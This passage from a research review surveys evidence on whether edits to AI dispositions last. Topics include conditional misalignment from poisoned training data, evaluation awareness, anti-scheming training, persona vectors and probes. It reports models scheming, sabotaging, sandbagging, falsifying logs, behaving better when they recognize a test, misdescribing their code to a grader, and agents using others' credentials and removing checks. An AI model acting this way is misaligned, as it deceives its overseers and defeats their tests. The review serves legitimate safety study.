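Even the successful interventions had uneven effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured cheating on impossible coding tasks a second time while checking whether another model could detect bad behavior by reading the trained model's reasoning. This time, the baseline and the trait-trained model cheated about equally often, in 49.7 and 47.3 percent of cases. On the test of deceptive tool use, the trait-trained model's score on prompts that neither model refused was more than double the baseline's but still low, at 0.122 compared with 0.050 on a scale where 1 is best.

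## Can a model pass its tests while the old disposition remains?

A model edited to stop hiding its mistakes may pass every test in a varied set and still have the old habit. The habit may appear only in a kind of situation the tests leave out, or the model may recognize the tests and behave better in them than elsewhere. Testers look for both problems with adversarial elicitation, a deliberate search for prompts or settings that bring back the old disposition. This search may also miss the habit if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

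### Misbehavior that needs a cue

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines three ways to prevent or repair misalignment caused by training on harmful data. A developer can mix benign examples into the harmful data, train on benign examples afterward, or add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable. Models trained in each of these ways did well on standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data, a pattern the paper calls conditional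 misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the recipes were poisonous. Then they asked the models eight questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. The table shows three of these pairs for GPT-4o trained with 20 percent poisonous recipes.

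| Topic of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version (percent) | Misaligned answers, sea-related version (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly / making money quickly in the maritime industry | 0 | 4.3 |
| Guests for a dinner party / guests for a seafood dinner party | 0 | 1.4 |
| Boredom on a road trip / boredom on a fishing trip | 0 | 8.7 |

The dinner party result rests on one or two answers in a hundred, so it is weak evidence by itself. But this model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of the eight questions, and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A developer who ran only those tests would have found nothing wrong. The misalignment was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even with 10 percent poisonous recipes.

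### Adding benign data

In the next experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. They asked the eight standard questions with no added prompt, and again with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as Python text.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, no added prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no added prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
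|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90 percent | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

*(Misaligned answers, in percent)*

In the original study, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, or 65 percent when the prompt suggested coding. Replacing a tenth of the code with benign chat nearly eliminated misaligned answers on the standard test. Under the coding prompt, however, reducing the insecure code from 90 to 20 percent of the data lowered GPT-4o's rate by less than three percentage points. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5 percent of the data.

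The averages also hide differences between questions, so a mixture that looks safe on average may be the worst one for a particular question. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, misaligned answers did not simply increase with the share of insecure code in the mixture, and extra training runs showed that this was not noise.

Training on benign chat after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. The paper describes this as ten times the rate without the prompt. Three training runs each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so the comparison is between about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 and about one. The effect is probably real, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers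 under the coding prompt and the researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1. For GPT-4o, though, the later training had removed nearly all of the misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Dubiński and colleagues describe, had already found a larger gap in a more realistic setting. Their models learned to exploit flaws in grading during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on agent tasks. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a similar weakness. Agent tasks are an obvious addition to a test battery, but few testers would think to ask about fishing trips.

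### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad answers in the training data but adds an instruction to the prompts that makes those answers appropriate, such as a statement that exploiting flaws in a coding test is allowed. The developer removes the instruction after training and hopes the model has tied the behavior to it rather than adopting the behavior in general. The behavior may still return whenever a prompt contains that instruction or something like it.

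Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that described the assistant as evil. Using this prompt in training reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but harmless system prompts, such as one that told the model to seek the truth, could bring it back. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

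In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained on this data claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time when a user asked for its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers, but the rate was close to 100 percent when the instruction was included.

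An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also revived the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers. Edits to a model's factual knowledge can fail in a similar way, producing the new answer after "is not" as well as after "is". Results also varied a lot between training runs, and an instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models but made others claim to be Hitler up to 90 percent of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt was much safer, because only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

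Companies usually train models on their own outputs and include their reasoning, and both practices seem to help. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with their reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Training on answers from the same source without the reasoning lowered it to 6.3 percent, so the reasoning explains only part of the improvement. When MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation in reinforcement learning, it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent.

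Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model's general tendencies and also ties some behavior to features of the training prompts, such as code templates. The repairs mostly reverse the general shift. The researchers still think developers may benefit from using them, because they often eliminate misbehavior on ordinary prompts and make it less common when those features are present. Their experiments show that a repair can leave conditional misalignment behind, but because they used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, they don't show how common this is in released models.

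### Measuring with matched pairs

A single prompt that revives an old disposition proves that it can come back, but not how much the prompt's wording matters. Matched pairs turn the search into a measurement. The tester writes $n$ questions in two versions that differ only in the suspected cue, and samples many answers to each. If $p_i$ is the rate of bad behavior on the plain version of question $i$ and $c_i$ is the rate on the version with the cue, the average effect of the cue is

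$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - p_i)$$

For the three recipe pairs in the table, $G = (4.3 + 1.4 + 8.7)/3 = 4.8$ percentage points.

Some cues would make any model behave worse, so the tester should also calculate $G$ for the unedited model and subtract it from the edited model's $G$. As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer has edited a model to admit its mistakes and suspects that it fails to do so when a user attaches a file.

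| Mistakes the model hides (percent) | Plain chat | Same request with a file attached | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Edited model | 10 | 46 | 36 |

The edit accounts for 32 of the 36 points, because it made the model more honest by 70 points in plain chat but by only 38 with a file. The edit therefore helps when there is a file, but it has not made the model honest everywhere. A third version of each request, with an irrelevant addition such as a comment about the weather, would show whether the effect is specific to files or comes from any extra material.

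The developer still has to choose which cues to test. The best source is the training data, including the data that produced the old disposition, because its topics, formats and system prompts could all be triggers. An outside auditor who has never seen the data is unlikely to guess them. The instruction never to adopt unexpected characters shows that even the developer could miss some.

### Harmful persona prompts

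A tester can also push a model directly toward the old behavior by assigning it a persona that behaves badly. Jagadeesh and colleagues did this with OpenAI's trait-trained model, whose training rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. One persona gave inaccurate or misleading medical guidance, another gave replies about mental health that OpenAI's rules forbid, and a third, the control, gave careful medical guidance. The table shows average alignment scores on five health and mental health evaluations, where 1 is the best possible score.

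| Prompt | Baseline model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental health persona | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 (64 percent) and the trait-trained model's by 0.119 (26 percent). The trait-trained model's higher starting score doesn't explain the difference, since its percentage loss was also smaller.

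The helpful persona raised the two models' scores by almost the same amount, 0.093 for the trait-trained model and 0.088 for the baseline. This rules out the explanation that training made the model less responsive to personas of any kind, which would protect it from harmful ones but also make it less useful.

These results are weaker evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker. The researchers used the same few prompts on both models and did not search for the most effective prompts against each. The trait-trained model may have different weak points, which these prompts would miss. The evaluations also covered only health and mental health, and the trait training included health. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would resist a persona that, for example, cheats on coding tasks.

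### Anti-scheming training and its three tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It does not always invalidate a result, because the model may still behave as it would anywhere else. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares the harmful case to the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and reduced the engine's pollution during them. For a language model to count as having a defeat device, some feature of the input must distinguish tests from ordinary use, the model's behavior must change with that feature, the change must be undisclosed, and it must improve the model's test scores.

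The most thorough experiment on this problem concerns scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Training against scheming might remove it or teach the model to hide it better, and either would improve the model's test scores. Schoen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these outcomes in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research. They tested whether the training worked in unfamiliar situations, whether models behaved well only because they recognized a test, and whether the training could suppress a bad goal that a model already had.

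Researchers trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They also require the model to report violations and to ask humans when it is unsure.

The training covered only one type of covert behavior, but the researchers tested the models in unfamiliar situations, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a drop in deception from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns that the two sets of figures come from different methods, but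 says one possible reason for the difference is that the models recognized when they were being tested.

After the training, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, and o4-mini's share rose from 0.9 to 5.5 percent. To find out whether such remarks affected behavior, Schoen and colleagues edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" and rarer when they inserted them.

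The models' stated awareness of being tested seems to explain only part of the improvement. If every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, its covert action rate would have been at most 4.9 percent, compared with 13 percent before training. For o4-mini, the limit would be 5.8 percent, compared with 8.7 percent before training. This assumes that the rates of covert actions and test mentions come from the same tests. It also leaves out runs in which a model recognized the test without writing so, and this unstated awareness could explain more of the improvement.

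For the last test, the researchers trained a version of o4-mini to have the goal of covertly sabotaging GPT-5, and then gave it the anti-scheming training. In the first round of tests afterward, the sabotage had mostly stopped, but when testers searched harder for failures, they still found cases in which the model pursued the planted goal.

### Does recognizing a test improve behavior?

Test recognition can also come from training for capabilities. During one stage of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, which included no safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* by studying a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it. They compared o3 late in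 that stage with the version OpenAI released after further training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after (percent) | Misaligned actions, before and after (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The model can falsify a log to avoid penalties | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| The model can fail a test on purpose to avoid losing abilities | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |

In the log test, the model may have acquired better reasons for behaving well, or it may have stopped writing about graders while still thinking about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet distinguish these explanations. In the other test, metagaming and misbehavior increased together, so reasoning about graders doesn't always make a model behave better.

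Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. For six models, the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

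The more familiar danger is that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two of Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time without the line and 7 percent with it. The older Fable 5.1 cheated 57 percent of the time without the line and 53 percent with it. This is another matched pair, with the announcement of a test as the cue. It covers only one environment, and peralice calls the work tentative, but the change in Fable 5.2 is large.

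In the same work, Fable 5.2 almost never appeared to cheat on most of a wider benchmark. When the grader marked a run as cheating, the model's explanation made the grader look wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code. A tester who uses a model's explanations to check the grader can therefore dismiss real failures.

The effect of observation also depends on the disposition. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas under a rule requiring them to set aside a value such as sympathy. Every model followed the rule more often when a cue suggested it was being monitored, with increases of about 5 to 50 percentage points averaged over 32 values. About a quarter of the variation came from particular combinations of model and value,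 although the wording of the rules also differed between values. A model that stays honest when it believes nobody is watching could still become less cautious, so testers have to measure the effect separately for each disposition.

### Awareness that a model does not mention

Most developers measure evaluation awareness by looking for remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning. This method misses a model that recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for the older Opus 4.5. But when the UK's AI Security Institute asked the models after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent. The question itself may have prompted the recognition, so Opus 4.6 may not have noticed all of those tests while it was working.

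*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), which also reports those figures, describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The symbol therefore showed when the model had recognized a test without saying so. Linear probes and two other methods all failed to predict the symbol reliably from the model's activations. The model added the symbol to nearly all its answers to standard multiple-choice questions, but to only 0.2 percent of its answers in a set of scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave. The experiment is therefore better evidence about exam-like questions than about the tests most relevant to dispositions.

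*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a related mismatch in six open models. In all six, a probe could tell test prompts from real conversations better than chance, but the models were hardly more likely to mention a test when given the prompts the probe scored as most test-like. The correlation between the probe's scores and these mentions stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for most of the models a random direction in the activations did about as well. Some of what the probe detects may be differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

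Recognizing a test distorts the result only if it changes the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that recognition and behavior are only weakly connected in open models, though its behavioral analysis examined only one model in depth. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it less likely to mention tests. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave.

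A developer needs to report how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior, as well as how often that awareness occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent or less in three earlier models. But according to cheema, the report contains little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse. A tester could estimate this by running each scenario with and without the features that suggest a test and comparing the rates of bad behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's beliefs through synthetic document finetuning to find out whether it is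 seeking reward.

### What a failed search shows

If testers try hard to bring back an old disposition and fail, they have shown only that their methods didn't find it with the effort they spent, not that it is gone. Even if the model gives thousands of answers without showing the disposition, testers can only estimate an upper limit on how often it fails on prompts like those they sampled.

Different tests of the same disposition can produce different results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for models that sabotage research without any encouragement and found none. It also ran continuation tests, which measure whether a model carries on with sabotage that is already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. These results are consistent with the first test,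 since a model that continues sabotage may never start it, but they show that the first test alone doesn't fully describe the behavior of three of the four models.

Real use can also reveal failures that a search misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI also gives auditing agents large computing budgets to search for bad behavior. According to Infobae, these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

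Testers who look for the old disposition and don't find it should therefore describe their search, including how many prompts they tried, whether they adapted the prompts to the model, whether they knew what was in its training data, and whether they tested long agent tasks as well as chats.

A developer can also check whether the same search would find a disposition known to be present. The o4-mini model with the planted sabotage goal suggests one way to do this. The developer could train the old disposition into a copy of the edited model, try to suppress it in ordinary tests, and give both models to testers who don't know which is which. If the testers can't find the disposition in the copy, their failure to find it in the edited model is little evidence that it is gone.

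## What do measurements inside the network add?

Even a determined search for an old disposition covers only the prompts testers think of, and it relies on what the model writes. Researchers can also measure the model's activations as it answers, in three main ways that support different kinds of claims.

| Measurement | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a property from the activations | The activations contain information about the property | The model may not use that information, or the probe may respond to something else, such as alarming words |
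| A researcher strengthens or removes a direction and watches the behavior | The direction can affect the behavior | The change may affect other behavior too, or just make the model incoherent |
| A researcher compares activations on the same prompts before and after an edit | The edit moved the activations in a certain direction, by a certain amount | Almost any training moves activations, often without changing the disposition |

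### How to compute a trait direction

A trait direction, or persona vector, is a steering direction for a trait such as sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard method in *Persona Vectors*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe a close variant. They prompt a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, using 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction. A second model discards replies that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt asked for. The researchers average the activations at one layer over the remaining replies of each kind, and subtract:

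$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Suppose a layer had two numbers instead of several thousand, and the trait is hiding mistakes.

| Replies | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hide mistakes | $(4, 5)$ and $(6, 7)$ | $(5, 6)$ |
| Admit mistakes | $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$ | $(2, 2)$ |

The direction is $v = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the same direction with length 1 is $(0.6, 0.8)$.

Now suppose an honesty edit changes the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from $(5, 5)$ to $(3, 4)$, a shift of $(-2, -1)$. The movement along the trait direction is

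$$(-2)(0.6) + (-1)(0.8) = -2.0$$

so the model has moved away from hiding mistakes. A different edit might shift the activations by $(4, -3)$. That is a larger change, with a length of 5 compared with about 2.2, but the movement along the trait direction is $4(0.6) - 3(0.8) = 0$.

A researcher can test whether the direction affects behavior by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. Adding $2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ would cancel the first edit's movement along the direction. If the model then hides mistakes again, the edit probably works at least partly through this direction.

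The method requires a model that will show the trait on request. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure could not extract a direction for some traits, although a direction from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. Failing to find a direction for dishonesty in an edited model is therefore weak evidence that the dishonesty is gone.

### Does movement along the direction predict behavior?

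According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether such movement can identify misaligned models during training. They fine-tuned four open models on various datasets, saved copies during training, and counted a copy as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. A monitor based on a single "evil" direction missed 8 of 217 dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 64 of 251 safe ones. A monitor based on seven directions, including honesty and sycophancy, missed 4 and wrongly flagged 5.

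The extra directions helped only with a more flexible statistical method. With the simple regression used for the single vector, the seven-direction monitor classified 81.0 percent of the copies correctly, compared with 84.6 percent for the single vector. The monitors rarely gave early warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the seven-direction monitor first flagged the danger at the same copy in which the behavior crossed the threshold. Even after recalibration, it also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, which is the kind of model a developer starts from when trying to repair a bad disposition.

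The training method can also affect how this movement should be interpreted. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight freely, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the change to a few directions. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time and had moved toward the misalignment direction. The fully fine-tuned model gave them 0.3 percent of the time and had moved away from it. These results fit the earlier correlation, but full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away by nearly the same amount, so the movement away came from the training method and was not evidence that the model had learned anything good.

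Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement back toward the base model, the version before instruction training. All four versions of the instruction-trained model had moved strongly in that direction, whether they were fine-tuned on secure or insecure code. The fully fine-tuned versions hardly misbehaved, so this shift alone doesn't show that fine-tuning has undone a model's alignment. To interpret a shift after an edit, a developer needs a control model trained in the same way on neutral data.

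### Character traits across subjects

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning can teach a model a character as well as bad content. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an assistant that was evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers from one subject and tested the models on the others.

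Both models showed the trained traits in the new subjects, though they showed evil less strongly than the other two. The evil models kept their scores on a general knowledge test, so a loss of ability doesn't explain their behavior. Models trained on ordinary wrong advice showed almost no malice. That contrast may depend on the data and on Su and colleagues' definition of misalignment, which requires clear harmful intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Drake and Eberstadt got misaligned answers about 22 percent of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

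For the internal analysis, Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B trained on health questions. Training data that pushed activations further along the evil direction led to more evil behavior. They also trained a version to be evil only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its evil behavior and its activations along the evil direction both stayed near normal levels without the phrase and rose sharply with it. The direction therefore tracked the trait well, but measuring it on prompts without the phrase would have missed the hidden disposition, as would behavioral tests on the same prompts.

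Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They also averaged activations over the model's replies, so "evil" activations may result from processing an evil reply rather than explain why the model wrote it. Nghiem and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began.

### Looking for a goal in a grid world

Goals are harder to find than traits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on finding its way through grids of walls to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. It did worse on larger grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time.

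The model also picked up a useless key in 17 percent of trials on a grid with no door, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves there were toward the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained a small neural network to read the contents of each square from activations recorded before the model started reasoning. On 11-by-11 grids, it got 75.7 percent of squares right, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. It placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, but it located walls poorly. A second decoder predicted the model's next move from activations recorded after reasoning. It was right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

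The decoded maps partly explained the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map, so the model may often have been moving toward the goal using an inaccurate internal map. Some of these matches would happen by chance, though, because there are only four possible moves. Overall, 82.5 percent of moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87 percent on the real grid, so the map predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the grid did. On the grids with the most walls, the map matched only 65.8 percent of moves.

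The probes decoded the goal square's position, which a model told to avoid the square would also need to represent. The evidence that this model was trying to reach the square therefore still comes from its moves.

### Does the model use what a probe reads?

A probe can be accurate even when the model does not use the information the probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma 2 9B into features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 percent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent.

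*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar case in a study of gambling choices. People often take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is final or only on paper. A direction in Gemma's activations distinguished the two situations, even on new prompts, but shifting the activations along that direction did not reliably change the model's choices. For an honesty edit, a probe might likewise show that the model's activations encode its mistake without showing whether that information affects what the model tells the user.

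### Does an old probe fit an edited model?

An edit can also change the activations that a probe relies on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the kind of update. Such drops were rare when the update only reduced the precision of the model's weights. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes whose performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

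But in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests worked about as well on later versions of four models, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. This is easier to reconcile with Duan's results because Tsatsos trained the probes on the same set of prompts as Duan's most stable probe. That probe had large drops in only 7.9 percent of cases, compared with 57.1 percent for Duan's probes for personal information. A developer can't assume that a probe for honesty will still work after an edit just because a probe for harmful requests does.

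Duan could usually recover the lost accuracy by retraining the probe on the updated model. Realigning the new activations with the old ones also worked and needed no labeled examples. For a disposition edit, however, realignment could cancel the shift the developer wants to measure. A safer method is to compute the trait direction separately in the unedited and edited models and report the movement along both directions.

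### Are goals inside the model at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in most mazes these goals lead to the same moves. Two systems can also pursue the same goal through different internal processes. Part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a researcher's model of an agent fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

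They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about edited models, since separately trained networks can store the same solution in very different weights. An edited model, however, starts from its parent's weights, and researchers can also compare the two models' activations on the same prompts.

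The conceptual objection is harder to answer. A probe trained on ordinary CoinRun levels could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", because both goals would give every training example the same label. Looking inside the network doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it comes from the probe's training data. But Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. A developer can claim that a measurement predicts behavior in new situations without claiming to have found the model's goal.

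### What interventions can establish

A probe may detect information that doesn't affect the model's behavior, and the best way to check is to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activations made as many as 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. These results are good evidence that the directions contribute to misalignment in this model. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, so the effect was not specific to broad misalignment.

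Drake and Eberstadt got a more mixed result. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not have this effect, so there may be no single misalignment direction that works everywhere. When they subtracted the direction while training a 7B model, misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 percent, while random directions caused no increase. They think training compensated by pushing the model harder toward the bad persona. Nadaf removed the directions entirely, so training could not push the model along them, which may explain the opposite outcomes.

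An intervention can also change more than the researcher wants. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model's activations differed between giving in to a user and agreeing because the user was right, but steering along one direction could not change one behavior without the other. An edit built from that direction might make a model less sycophantic but also less likely to agree with correct statements.

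Interventions have so far given better evidence for internal traits than for internal goals. Arghal and colleagues replaced a model's activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal square was in a different position. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once.

### Combining internal and behavioral results

Internal measurements are most useful when they could contradict the behavioral ones. The table uses the example of an edit meant to stop a model from hiding its mistakes.

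| Behavior after the edit | Measurement inside the network | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| More honest across varied tests | The model has moved away from the hiding direction; reversing the movement restores the old behavior, and a random change of the same size does not | Strong support for the claim that the edit works at least partly through this direction |
| More honest | A control model trained on neutral data has moved just as far | The movement adds no support, because training in general may have caused it |
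| More honest | No movement along a direction taken from the unedited model | The direction may be out of date, or the edit may work in another way |
| More honest on ordinary prompts | Activations move toward hiding when the user attaches a file | Doubt about the edit, and a reason to test many more prompts with files |
| No more honest | The model has moved away from the hiding direction | The edit has failed, whatever the direction seems to show |

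An edit may have worked even if an old direction still steers the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from very early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. A better test is to compare how strongly a researcher has to steer the edited and unedited models along the direction before the old behavior returns. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the misalignment directions from a model's weights after harmful training, and the disposition survived all three. In the clearest case, it reappeared at the same steering strength as without the edit, and about 97 percent of the internal signal had re-formed among the directions that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

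## Does an edit that stays in the weights keep its effect after fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a model for some other purpose after editing it. The fine-tuning could bring the old behavior back by reversing the edit's weight changes, or by altering other weights while leaving those changes in place. Experiments with edits to facts show that many stop working after fine-tuning. An experiment on brevity and refusal showed that an edit can stop working while almost all of it is still in the weights.

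### Edited facts after fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on question-answering tasks unrelated to the edits. They tested 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows some of the success rates for 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

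| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning (percent) | After LoRA (percent) | After full fine-tuning (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
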